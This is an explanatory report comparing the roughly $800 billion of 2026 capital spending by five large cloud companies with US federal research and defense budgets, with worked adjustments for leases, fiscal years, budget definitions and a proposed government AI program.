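# AI capital spending by the largest cloud companies compared with US federal research and defense budgets

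## What is being compared and why

Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta and Oracle own or rent many of the world's largest data centers, the warehouse-sized buildings full of computers where artificial intelligence runs. People in the industry call such companies hyperscalers. In 2026 the five expect to spend roughly $800 billion on buildings, computers and other long-lived assets, most of it for AI. The US government's budget for research and development, which covers work on cancer, spacecraft, fusion and fighter jets, is about $200 billion a year.

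The companies' $800 billion is four times the government's $200 billion, but the ratio needs adjusting before anyone can use it because the figures measure different things. The $800 billion is a forecast of purchases, mostly of equipment, while the $200 billion is the total the government is legally permitted to commit in contracts, mostly for people's work. Only part of the companies' spending goes into developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), which is the work a government might want to do itself.

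### What the companies buy

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets that last more than a year, such as buildings, servers and power equipment. Companies normally record electricity bills and the pay of engineers who design AI models as running costs rather than capex, in a separate part of the accounts.

Most of the money is spent on computers. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported $41 billion of capex for the three months from April to June. Roughly two thirds went to short-lived assets, mainly CPUs (the general-purpose processors found in any computer) and GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI), and the rest to long-lived assets. The total included $5.6 billion of finance leases, mostly for large data center sites. Accountants treat such leases much like purchases. The split is similar at Alphabet, which divides its spending by kind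 of asset instead of lifespan. According to S&P Global (2026), about 60% of Alphabet's planned 2026 capex is for servers and 40% is for data centers and networking equipment.

Those computers do two kinds of AI work. Training creates a model, and inference runs the finished model for users, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question. A company can often use the same machines for both, and for ordinary cloud services too. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, called the company's infrastructure "pretty fungible" across the models that customers choose, and linked the spending on chips to customers who mix AI and non-AI computing. This flexibility makes it hard to work out from Microsoft's accounts how much it spends on frontier AI. A government that wanted its own frontier model would need computing for training and for the experiments that come before it, but not necessarily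 enough to serve hundreds of millions of customers.

The $800 billion also rests on guidance, the companies' own public forecasts of their spending for a coming period, and these can change. Microsoft's changed twice in a few months for unrelated reasons. In July the company lengthened the assumed working life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years. Under accounting rules, that turns more of its future leases into operating leases, which do not count as capex, so Microsoft restated its expectation for calendar 2026 at about $175 billion while saying that its investment plans had not otherwise changed. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the largest spenders, reports that Microsoft took off another $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, which meant that some computing would arrive later than planned.

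Guidance is also not binding. Hood told analysts that chips have fairly short lead times, so the company could slow the largest part of its spending if demand fell.

### What a federal research budget buys

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies what to count as research and development. Its definition, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026), centers on "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge". The work can be basic research, which seeks new knowledge for its own sake; applied research, which has a practical aim; or experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to make or improve a product.

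Federal R&D budgets pay for people's work. A grant from the National Institutes of Health pays a university for the time of scientists and graduate students, along with their reagents and lab animals. A defense research contract pays a company's engineers to design and test a prototype. R&D budgets also pay the staff of federal laboratories. The capex figure excludes the salary of a machine-learning researcher hired by Google, but the R&D figure would include that person's salary if a federal grant paid it at a university.

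Federal R&D spending also includes equipment and buildings, under separate categories. OMB's equipment category covers programs of $1 million or more to buy or build items such as mass spectrometers, research vessels and DNA sequencers. Its facilities category can include land, a sewer line or housing at a remote site. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the government's statistical office for research, calls equipment and facilities together "R&D plant".

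R&D plant, the federal budget category closest to capital spending, makes up only a small part of the research budget. It also leaves out some computing, because cloud time that a scientist rents with grant money counts as the conduct of research rather than as equipment.

The federal figure has two further limits. The government buys many durable assets, such as warships and dams, outside its research budget, so a small R&D plant budget does not show that it cannot pay for large ones. The statistical center's survey of research obligations also excludes the CIA and the National Security Agency, so it omits any AI work those agencies fund.

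### How federal money moves

After a company's board approves a data center, its managers can start signing contracts the same week. Federal money takes longer and has a different name at each stage.

The President's budget request is weak evidence of what the government will spend, because Congress need not follow it. *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process*, from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes the request as the starting point for what Congress does next. For fiscal 2026, the President asked for deep cuts to civilian science, but Congress gave all five main research agencies more than the White House had requested. The National Science Foundation got 124% more, by the Congressional Research Service's count.

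Congress then acts through two kinds of law, which news reports often confuse. An authorization sets up a program and its terms, and usually provides no money. An appropriation provides budget authority, which is the legal power to commit federal funds. Authorization laws can also fund some programs directly, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Social Security spending, for example, does not need an annual vote, but most federal research spending does. The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends. If Congress has not passed its appropriations by October 1, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that typically keeps agencies funded at the previous year's level.

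An agency with budget authority can incur an obligation, a legally binding commitment such as a signed contract or an awarded grant. It usually has one or more years to do so before any unused authority lapses. The last step is the outlay, when the government pays.

Suppose the President asks for $90 for an agency to buy a research computer in fiscal 2026, and Congress appropriates $100. The agency now has $100 of budget authority and has spent nothing. In the summer of 2026 it signs an $80 contract with a supplier. The first racks arrive in September and the Treasury pays $30 for them. Congress made this money available for two years, as it does for the Pentagon's research account, so the agency can commit the other $20 to installation in fiscal 2027. The remaining bills arrive as the work gets done.

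| | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget authority | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Obligations | $80 | $20 | $0 | $100 |
| Outlays | $30 | $45 | $25 | $100 |

An official could truthfully say that the government spent $100, $80 or $30 on the computer in fiscal 2026. The choice of figure matters a great deal for a program that starts from nothing and grows fast, as a crash program in AI would. It matters little for a program whose budget hardly changes from year to year, because payments on earlier commitments about equal the new budget authority.

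Budget authority is the usual measure of a federal budget, and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026) uses it. Reported totals can vary unexpectedly even within this measure. Congress funded fiscal 2025 at fiscal 2024 levels, yet the reported R&D total fell by 5%, or about $10 billion. The Congressional Research Service could not establish why. One possible explanation it gave is that the 2024 figure includes money left over from earlier years. Another is that the administration moved funds from research to other activities within the same accounts.

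### Where the question comes from

Congress created the bipartisan US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China. On November 19, 2024, the commission sent Congress its *2024 Report to Congress*, which contained 32 recommendations and had the votes of all 12 commissioners. The first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

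The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second standard is much higher than the first. The commission suggested that Congress give the executive branch broad authority, with funding to match, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also suggested that the secretary of defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the top grade in a system that requires suppliers to fill the government's priority orders before any others.

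The recommendation named no sum and left open how much of the program would be the government's own, since the intended contractors include the companies whose spending would far exceed that of a small program. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) took the idea to mean a project that the US government initiates, that pools the private sector's AI computing, and that spends a share of national income comparable to the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program at its peak (about 0.4% and 0.8% of GDP, respectively). They estimated that such a project could train a model by the end of 2027 with around 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

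That estimate, however, assumes ample investment and political support, because Berg and Ho wanted to concentrate on chips and electricity. Their scenario also relies heavily on pooling. They estimate that bringing existing private computing under one organization would by itself move progress forward by about a year. A government could in principle do that by contract or by compulsion, without appropriating nearly as much money as the machines are worth. Buying a comparable stock of machines would take far more money, and the price has been rising. By Fitzgerald's figures, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $250 billion on capex in 2024, the year of the commission's report. In the third quarter of 2026 alone they spent more than $210 billion.

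### The sizes, the two questions and the steps

Those four companies' capital spending guidance for 2026 totals about $720–740 billion, and adding Oracle brings the total to roughly $800 billion. The US government spends about $200 billion a year on R&D, roughly half of it military. If they took the same share of today's economy, the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost about $122 billion and Apollo's about $244 billion, based on Berg and Ho's 2025 figures.

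The commission's proposal raises the questions of whether any plausible appropriation could match what private companies spend on frontier AI, and whether a state program would be a junior participant beside them. A state program here means an effort to build frontier AI that the government both funds and directs. Its position may not depend only on its funding. A program with less money than Microsoft might still lead if the law gave it first access to chips. Even a well-funded program might depend on the companies for its computers, its staff and perhaps its models.

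The comparison runs in this order:

1. Add up the five companies' capital spending since 2023, keeping actual spending apart from guidance.
2. Add up the federal side over the same years: all research and development, then the Department of Energy's science office and the Pentagon's research accounts.
3. Put both sides on the same basis, so that the years match and equipment stands against equipment.
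4. Estimate how much of the private total pays for frontier AI.
5. Test what Congress could appropriate, given how it passes budgets and what it has paid for before.
6. Judge whether a state program of that size would be junior, taking into account the government's powers as well as its money.

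## Adding up the five companies' capital spending since 2023

The largest cloud companies' capital spending totaled about $811 billion from 2023 through 2025, and they will probably spend almost that much in 2026 alone. Both figures come from the fund manager Vanguard's yearly totals, which use the companies' reported spending and analysts' consensus forecasts (roughly, the average forecast).

| Calendar year | Capex ($ billions) | Change from the year before | Status |
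|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 159 | +21% | Actual |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% | Actual |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% | Actual |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% | Actual |
| 2026 | 777 | +87% | Part actual, part forecast |
| 2027 | about 1,100 | about +42% | Forecast |

Spending fell slightly in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It began to surge in 2024, and growth has sped up every year since. Part of the 2026 total is a forecast because the companies have reported only three quarters of the year.

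Vanguard's chart does not name the companies it covers. Fitzgerald counts about $250 billion in 2024 for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone, $9 billion more than Vanguard's total. Vanguard's group is unlikely to be smaller than those four, so Vanguard probably defines capital spending more narrowly, most likely by leaving out finance leases. The table is good evidence of the trend, but its totals are probably a little low.

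### The five companies in 2026

Vanguard also gives no split by company. The next table shows each company's spending in the latest quarter, the same quarter a year earlier, and 2026 so far. Most of the figures come from Fitzgerald, and the 2025 figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are calculated from its growth rates. Microsoft's 2025 figure is from Directions on Microsoft (2025), and Oracle's is from Fortune (2025). Oracle's latest quarter is from Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*.

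| $ billions | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Growth | First nine months of 2026 | Full-year 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 36 | 78.7 | 118% | about 178* | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 24 | 51.4 | 114% | 132 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 34.9 | 45.2 | 30% | about 119* | about 170 |
| Meta | 19 | 34.9 | 80% | 86 | 135–145 |
| Four companies | 114 | 210 | 84% | 515 | 720–740 |
| Oracle | 8.5 | 28.5 | 235% | 64* | about 85* |
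| Five companies | 123 | 239 | 94% | 579 | 805–825 |

*Estimates. Microsoft's is its full-year guidance minus its guidance for the fourth quarter, and Amazon's is what remains of the four-company total. Oracle's quarters end a month earlier than the others', and the working for its full year is below.*

The first four companies spent 22% more in the third quarter than in the second. Amazon alone spent almost $79 billion, about 65% of it on its cloud business, Amazon Web Services. The rest went to its other businesses, so a good part of the largest figure in the table has little to do with AI data centers. Alphabet's growth is easier to attribute to AI data centers because the vast majority of its capital spending goes to technical infrastructure. Quartz reported that in the fall of 2025 Alphabet expected to spend $91–93 billion that year. Its guidance for 2026 is more than double that.

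To meet its guidance, Alphabet has to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $51 billion in the third. Meta has to spend at least $49 billion to meet its own, about 40% more than it has ever spent in a quarter. Either company could fall short if chip deliveries or construction run late.

If Amazon spent about $178 billion by the end of September, its full-year guidance of $220 billion leaves only $42 billion for the fourth quarter, little more than half of what it spent in the third. Such a drop seems unlikely when the company says it will spend more next year. More likely, Amazon's guidance covers only cash purchases, while Fitzgerald also counts finance leases. If so, Amazon's full-year total by Fitzgerald's method will be well above $220 billion, and $720–740 billion is too low for the four companies together.

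### Leases and Microsoft's changing guidance

A company can pay to have a data center built or sign a long lease on one. Microsoft includes finance leases in its capex and counts the full principal value of each in the quarter the lease starts, so a single large site can raise a quarter's figure. From April to September 2026, it reported $86 billion of capex and paid $75 billion in cash for property and equipment. Counting only cash would lower Microsoft's figure for those six months by about 13%.

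This comparison should include leases because it aims to measure how much infrastructure the companies are acquiring. Without leases, the total would depend on how each company chose to finance its buildings. But adding Amazon's guidance to Microsoft's combines a figure that includes leases with one that doesn't.

Lease accounting also explains most of the fall in Microsoft's guidance. In April, Microsoft expected to invest roughly $190 billion in calendar 2026. The July accounting change lowered the figure to $175 billion by moving about $15 billion of leases out of capex. Late deliveries of outside capacity then lowered it to about $170 billion, according to the transcript of Microsoft's October call (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

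Only the last $5 billion changes what Microsoft will have by the end of the year, and the company expects those deliveries between January and June 2027. Microsoft will still lease the $15 billion of buildings, but it will pay for them as rent, which lowers operating cash flow and isn't counted in capex. Adding the $15 billion back makes 2026 comparable with earlier years, whose figures include such leases, and brings the five companies' total for 2026 to about $820–840 billion.

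The April guidance also included about $25 billion, or 13% of the $190 billion, for higher component prices. That money buys no extra computing, so capital spending has grown faster than the number of machines. A government buying the same parts would face the same prices.

### Converting fiscal years, with Oracle as the example

Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May. Microsoft's spending for a calendar year is the second half of one fiscal year plus the first half of the next. This conversion matters most when spending is rising quickly. More than half of Microsoft's capital spending for calendar 2026 falls between July and December, which is part of its fiscal 2027.

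Oracle's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters. The closest fit for calendar 2026 is December 2025 through November 2026, which covers the second half of fiscal 2026 and the first half of fiscal 2027.

Stan (2026), in *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*, gives the total for fiscal 2026, and Fortune's report from December 2025 gives the first two quarters. The latest quarter and Oracle's guidance for fiscal 2027 supply the rest:

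1. December 2025 to May 2026: $55.7 billion for the whole fiscal year, minus $8.5 billion and about $12 billion for its first two quarters, leaves about $35 billion.
2. June to August 2026: $28.5 billion.
3. September to November 2026: Oracle's guidance for fiscal 2027 is $90–95 billion. Taking off the $28.5 billion already spent leaves $62–67 billion for three quarters, or about $21 billion for one.

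The sum is about $85 billion. The third step assumes that Oracle spreads the remaining money evenly, which it may not do, but the estimate is still much better than an unadjusted fiscal-year figure. The fiscal 2026 figure would be $29 billion too low, and the fiscal 2027 figure would be $5–10 billion too high. The two differ this much because Oracle's capital spending has grown so fast. Fortune (2026) reported that it was only $21.2 billion in fiscal 2025.

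Oracle expects net cash capex of about $70 billion in fiscal 2027, according to *Oracle's AI investments spook investors despite impressive earnings and revenue beats* (Wheatley, 2026). Its guidance for gross capex is $20–25 billion higher, mainly because some customers pay Oracle in advance for the GPUs it will run for them. From June to August, Oracle's capex was $28.5 billion gross and $18 billion after subtracting such prepayments.

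Oracle's net capital spending shows how much it must fund itself, which is what its lenders care about. Its gross capital spending shows how much equipment it is buying, so that figure is better for comparison with a government, which would also have to buy equipment. However, the gross figure could lead to double counting if a customer that prepays Oracle also records the payment as its own capital spending.

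Even the gross figure excludes some machines. Oracle (2026) said in its June results that some customers buy GPUs themselves and supply them for Oracle to operate. Prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts totaled $75 billion.

### Why published totals for 2026 differ

Published totals for big technology companies' capital spending in the same year include about $740 billion, $777 billion and $828 billion. The totals differ because sources include different companies and define spending differently.

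The $740 billion is the top of Fitzgerald's range for four companies, without Oracle. The $828 billion is from *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It combines the top of the range for each of the same four companies with up to $88 billion for SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now includes the AI developer xAI. This total also leaves out Oracle, but because SpaceX's figure is close to Oracle's, it could be mistaken for the total for the five companies compared here.

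It is less clear how Vanguard reached $777 billion, but counting only cash spending gives nearly the same total. This count assumes that Amazon spends $220 billion and that Alphabet and Meta spend the midpoints of their ranges, $200 billion and $140 billion. Microsoft's cash purchases add about $148 billion if the ratio of the last two quarters holds for the year, and Oracle's net figure adds about $70 billion, for a total of $778 billion. The match may be a coincidence, but the gap in the 2024 figures also suggested that Vanguard leaves out leases.

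Roughly $800 billion is a reasonable approximation of these five companies' capital spending since 2023. A more precise comparison requires stating whether the figure includes Oracle and whether it includes leases.

### What the companies and analysts expect for 2027

None of the five has published a number for calendar 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Microsoft expects spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027, partly because of higher memory and storage costs and partly because of the late deliveries from 2026. Fitzgerald's summary of early guidance includes no comparable statement from Meta. Oracle's $90–95 billion covers June 2026 through May 2027, so it includes only five months of calendar 2027.

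Analysts expect the companies' capital spending to reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027, according to the consensus in Vanguard's chart, and Fitzgerald thinks that his four companies alone will probably reach $1 trillion. The consensus then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year through 2030.

These forecasts have limited reliability because analysts tend to follow the companies' own guidance. Just before Alphabet's July results, S&P Global put the consensus forecast for the company's 2026 capex at $187.8 billion, within Alphabet's guidance of $180–190 billion. Alphabet then raised its guidance to $195–205 billion. The four companies' combined guidance rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, so the early forecasts for 2026 were too low by at least a tenth. A forecast for 2030 could be wrong by far more, in either direction.

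### Commitments that capex leaves out

Capital spending includes a building or a chip once a company has it. The companies have also signed contracts for things they do not have yet, and those contracts have grown faster than capital spending.

*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) found $1.08 trillion of future obligations in Alphabet's quarterly filing, with payments extending past 2031. At the end of September 2026, the total included $924 billion in purchase commitments, up from $332 billion in March. The other $152 billion was for leases not yet begun and other obligations.

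Adding the trillion in commitments to Alphabet's capex would be a mistake, because capex is spending in one year, while the commitments cover many years, and some of the energy contracts run until 2054. The two also overlap, since a chip ordered for one of Alphabet's own data centers is a purchase commitment today and becomes capex on delivery. Other commitments will never become capex. Electricity and content licenses are running costs, and chips that Alphabet buys to resell in complete systems are inventory.

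Commitments due soon are more useful than the total for judging next year's spending. Of the $811 billion that Alphabet had committed by the end of June, about $201 billion was due within a year, according to 金融界's *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. That is about as much as Alphabet's total capital spending for 2026.

The Wall Street Journal added up purchase and lease commitments at nine companies, the five compared here plus Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and SpaceX. 凤凰网's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), a Chinese summary of the analysis, gives the total as about $3 trillion, most of it related to AI. Purchase commitments made up $1.9 trillion, and leases that had not yet begun made up the other $1.2 trillion, about four times the figure a year earlier. The nine companies' capital spending over the past year was about $600 billion. The $3 trillion does not measure what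 the five cloud companies owe, because the group includes chip makers, whose orders serve the same data centers.

Leases stay off a company's balance sheet until they begin, and Meta has made heavy use of this. For example, it agreed to rent its Hyperion data center in Louisiana for four years from 2029, with options to stay for up to 20. It also promised to cover the losses of the project's bondholders if it leaves before the 20 years are up. Meta considers such a payment unlikely, so it records no liability for it. The first four years' rent, about $12.3 billion, will stay off the balance sheet until the lease starts.

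By June 2026 Meta had signed $347 billion of leases that had not begun, more than twice its capex guidance for the year. Meta's capex excludes some of the construction behind these leases. Meta owns 20% of the ventures building its sites in Louisiana and Texas. The sites are expected to cost $41 billion, of which outside investors put up $33 billion. Fitzgerald was unsure whether even Meta's own 20% would appear in its capex.

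Two smaller items support the same conclusion. Fortune (2026) found about $51 billion in Alphabet's July filing for backstopping other companies' data centers, which Alphabet may have to pay if those companies cannot. Alphabet has also started renting computing capacity from other cloud providers because it cannot build fast enough, and it warned investors that this capacity costs more than its own.

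Capital spending understates how much computing the five companies will control, and probably understates Meta's and Alphabet's most. No one can correct the figures precisely, because the companies disclose little about what they have ordered or when it will arrive.

### How long the companies can keep spending

Until recently the largest of these companies paid for their data centers out of profits and had plenty left over. The usual measure of what is left is free cash flow, which is the cash a business generates from its operations minus its capex. For Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta combined, free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the twelve months ending September 2025 to $62 billion in the twelve months ending September 2026. Most of the fall came in the final quarter, as the figure for the twelve months ending June 2026 was still $151 billion.

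Of the five companies, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in its latest quarter, at $18.6 billion, and it expects to stay positive through June 2027. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over a year, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time in its history. In the third quarter it was minus $9.1 billion, despite a profit of $26.2 billion. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that capex came to 121% of operating cash flow. Part of the shortfall came from unusual payments, including a European Commission fine and a large bill for chips that Alphabet will resell. The company also sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes.

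Oracle depends on outside money far more than the others. In fiscal 2026 its operations brought in $32 billion and it spent $55.7 billion on capital spending projects. It raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in stock, and planned to raise about $40 billion more in fiscal 2027. Oracle (2026) reported that by September it had sold $20 billion of new stock as part of that plan. Its free cash flow for June to August was minus $5 billion, but that seems to include about $10 billion that customers paid in advance for hardware, so it may overstate any improvement.

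The equipment also wears out or goes out of date. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking gear, which it expects to use for six years. At Microsoft, short-lived equipment was about three quarters of capital spending. A company that wants to keep the same amount of computing will have to replace most of it in the early 2030s. A state program that bought its own machines would also have to replace them, so a single large appropriation would not be enough.

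Investors have become nervous. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. On October 30 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chip maker Intel. Microsoft's shares, by contrast, rose about 4% after it reported lower capital spending than analysts had expected and faster cloud growth.

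The borrowing could also hurt businesses outside AI. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, warned Quiroz-Gutierrez that it could raise the cost of capital for other companies. If the investments do not pay off, Tomic added, a downturn among the technology giants could spread through the wider economy.

However, demand for computing still exceeds what the companies can supply. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew 48% in the third quarter even though some expected capacity arrived late. Customers had signed contracts worth $677 billion with Microsoft and $664 billion with Oracle for services not yet delivered. The value of those contracts depends on the customers' ability to pay, and some of the largest customers are AI developers.

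The Wall Street Journal's analysis suggests that the companies have less freedom to slow down than Hood described, because they cannot cancel most of their purchase commitments and leases. The two claims are compatible if they refer to different years. The companies have already committed to a great deal of spending for 2027, and only a financial shock would probably cause a sharp fall that year. By 2029 or 2030 they will have had time to let contracts run down, so the plateau in the consensus forecast depends on AI revenue growing fast enough to pay for that level of spending.

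If credit tightened before then, Oracle would probably have to cut first, because its operations don't bring in enough cash to cover its capital spending. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta could keep spending for a while by drawing on savings or selling stock. Microsoft could pay for its current plans out of its own cash flow. It could also redirect to data centers some of the money it returns to shareholders, which came to more than $43 billion in its last fiscal year.

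## Adding up federal research, DOE science and defense research budgets

Federal research budgets changed far less between 2024 and 2026 than the companies' yearly capital spending, which more than tripled. The US government budgeted about $202 billion for research and development in fiscal 2024 and about $192 billion in fiscal 2025. The total for fiscal 2026 is probably $215–220 billion, including about $25 billion of one-time money for the military.

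If the fiscal 2023 research budget was also close to $200 billion, the government will have budgeted roughly $800 billion over four years. The five companies expect to spend about that much in 2026 alone, though the two totals are not yet on the same basis.

The table below gives budget authority in billions of dollars. It starts with fiscal 2024 because the detailed breakdowns from the Congressional Research Service and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics start in that year.

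| $ billions | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total federal research and development | 202.3 actual | 192.2 preliminary | 181.4 requested; about 215–220 enacted* | — |
| DOE Office of Science | 8.2 actual | 8.2 enacted | 7.1 requested; 8.4 enacted | 7.1 requested; 8.5 House committee |
| Its computing program | — | 1.04 enacted | 1.02 requested; 1.12 enacted | 1.10 requested; 1.18 House committee |
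| DoD development account | 148.1 actual | 143.7 enacted | 143.2 requested; 148.6 enacted | — |
| DoD science and technology | 21.5 actual | 18.9 preliminary | 17.9 requested | — |
| Whole defense budget | about 990* | about 930* | about 1,060* | 1,500 requested |

*An asterisk marks an estimate, with the working below. A dash means no comparable figure. Both figures for total research in fiscal 2026 include money from the 2025 reconciliation law, as does the defense total for that year. The two DoD research rows do not include it.*

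The rows overlap, so they cannot be added together. The Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science funds physical science and the national laboratories' open supercomputers. The Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, has a development account that mostly funds building and testing weapons. DoD science and technology is the early-stage part of that account.

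The estimate for total research in fiscal 2026 is the fiscal 2025 total adjusted for the changes Congress made at the five main research agencies, which gives $190–195 billion, plus about $25 billion from the reconciliation law. It could be off by a few billion dollars because Congress votes on whole agency accounts, and nobody knows exactly how much of each account will later be reported as research.

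The defense totals for fiscal 2024 and 2025 are calculated from the statistical center's figures for defense research and its share of the whole defense budget. In fiscal 2024, defense research was $105.7 billion, or 10.7% of the budget, so the total was about $990 billion. The 2024 total was probably higher than the 2025 total because Congress passed extra money in fiscal 2024 for Israel, Ukraine and the Indo-Pacific.

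*Innovation Lightbulb*, a series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the fiscal 2027 request of just over $1.5 trillion as a 42% increase, which implies about $1.06 trillion for fiscal 2026.

### Two meanings of defense research

The DoD development account was $148.1 billion in fiscal 2024. The government's official figure for all defense research that year was only $105.7 billion, even though it also includes nuclear weapons research at the Department of Energy. The official figure is smaller because the two use different definitions of development.

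The difference dates from July 2016, when OMB, the White House budget office, narrowed its definition of development to experimental development, starting with fiscal 2017. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the exclusions include demonstrations that test a system's costs and benefits for a particular use, and work to get a product ready for full production, such as tooling up a factory. Agencies now generally report this money as investment in equipment.

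The change removed about a third of DoD's account, according to fiscal 2024 figures from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The department sorts its development money into eight numbered categories, called budget activities, and OMB leaves out the last two.

| Budget activity | Fiscal 2024, $ billions | Counts as federal research and development? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | 2.6 | Yes |
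| 2. Applied research | 7.6 | Yes |
| 3. Advanced technology development | 11.3 | Yes |
| 4. Advanced components and prototypes | 39.7 | Yes |
| 5. System development and demonstration | 26.2 | Yes |
| 6. Management support, including test ranges | 9.3 | Yes |
| 7. Operational system development | 50.6 | No |
| 8. Software and digital technology pilot programs | 0.9 | No |
| Whole account | 148.1 | |

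Activity 7 pays for upgrades to weapons that are already in service or have approval for full production. Writing new radar software for an existing fighter jet may be much the same work as writing it for a prototype, but OMB counts only the prototype work as research.

The same year works out as follows under the two definitions:

1. The whole DoD development account is $148.1 billion.
2. Removing activities 7 and 8, which total $51.4 billion, leaves $96.7 billion.
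3. Adding $2.3 billion of research that DoD funds from other accounts, some of it medical, gives $99.0 billion for the department.
4. Adding $6.7 billion for the Department of Energy's work on nuclear weapons, naval reactors and related subjects gives $105.7 billion for defense research.
5. Adding $93.7 billion of civilian research gives a federal total of $199.3 billion.

Subtracting the $148.1 billion account from the $199.3 billion total would give $51 billion for all civilian research, little more than half the real figure. It would also put the military's share at 74%, when it was actually 53%.

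Under the older definition, the federal total for fiscal 2024 would have been about $251 billion. The narrower total is a better measure of how much research the government pays for, while the whole account better shows how much money DoD already spends through technology contractors. That spending matters if Congress ever asks the department to run a large AI program.

Only the first three activities make up DoD science and technology, which totaled $21.5 billion in fiscal 2024. That is about 15% of the development account and 2% of the whole defense budget. Even activities that count as research under the narrow definition can have little to do with science. The Missile Defense Agency had $8.7 billion in research money in fiscal 2024, about twice as much as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military's best-known sponsor of speculative technology.

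The account's total in the fiscal 2026 request was almost unchanged from 2025. But the request for operational system development rose by about $2.5 billion, while the request for science and technology fell by $1 billion.

Estimates of the science and technology budget also differ. For fiscal 2025, the center's figures add up to $18.9 billion, while the Congressional Research Service gives $21.3 billion. The $2.4 billion gap is in applied research and nearly equals the $2.5 billion that Congress provided for research in another part of the defense law that year, mostly through the military health program. The 2026 requests show a similar match, so the Congressional Research Service probably includes this money and the center does not.

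The table uses the center's series for all three years, except in the development account row. Taking 2024 from one source and 2025 from the other would have made science and technology funding look almost flat, when the center's figures show a 12% fall. The development account row mixes the two sources, so its 2024 figure is probably about $2 billion too low relative to the later ones.

### Why official totals for the same year differ

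For fiscal 2024, the Congressional Research Service puts federal research and development at $202.3 billion, and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics puts it at $199.3 billion. Both measure budget authority and start from what agencies report to OMB. The Congressional Research Service used figures that OMB sent it in July 2025, while the center kept collecting data until November, adding details from the agencies' budget documents and staff. About $2.3 billion of the $3 billion gap is in the figures for DoD.

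The gap is slightly wider for fiscal 2025, when the two totals are $192.2 billion and $188.6 billion. The center's figure is preliminary. The center collected most of the detail by May 2025 and may have missed some late changes in the law that funded that year.

The center's survey of obligations can give a third total because agencies often commit money later than they receive it. Obligations and budget authority measure different stages of the budget process, so a difference between their totals does not by itself show a cut or an increase.

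These differences are 1–2% of the total, too small to change any conclusion about spending on the companies' scale. The choice of definition matters more because it changes the total by $51 billion. One-time money also matters, and it had its largest effect in fiscal 2026.

### The $37.1 billion from the 2025 reconciliation law

A budget reconciliation law signed in July 2025 gave defense $156.2 billion on top of regular appropriations, for uses such as shipbuilding, missile defense and munitions. According to the Congressional Research Service, OMB assumed that $37.1 billion of this would go to DoD research and counted that amount in the fiscal 2026 request.

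With that money included, the request raised DoD research by 23% and cut the federal total by 6%. The Congressional Research Service calculates that without it, DoD research would have fallen by 18% and the federal total by 25%.

The 18% fall is probably far too large. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics leaves out the reconciliation law, and its figures show the request for DoD research falling by only 3%, from $90.6 billion to $88.0 billion. OMB's figure with the extra money was $112.9 billion, which is about $25 billion above the center's $88.0 billion, not $37.1 billion.

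The other $12 billion was probably for late-stage development, which the narrow definition excludes. That would be a third of the extra money, about the same share as late-stage work has in the regular account. If so, OMB's total never included the full $37.1 billion, and subtracting all of it takes off too much.

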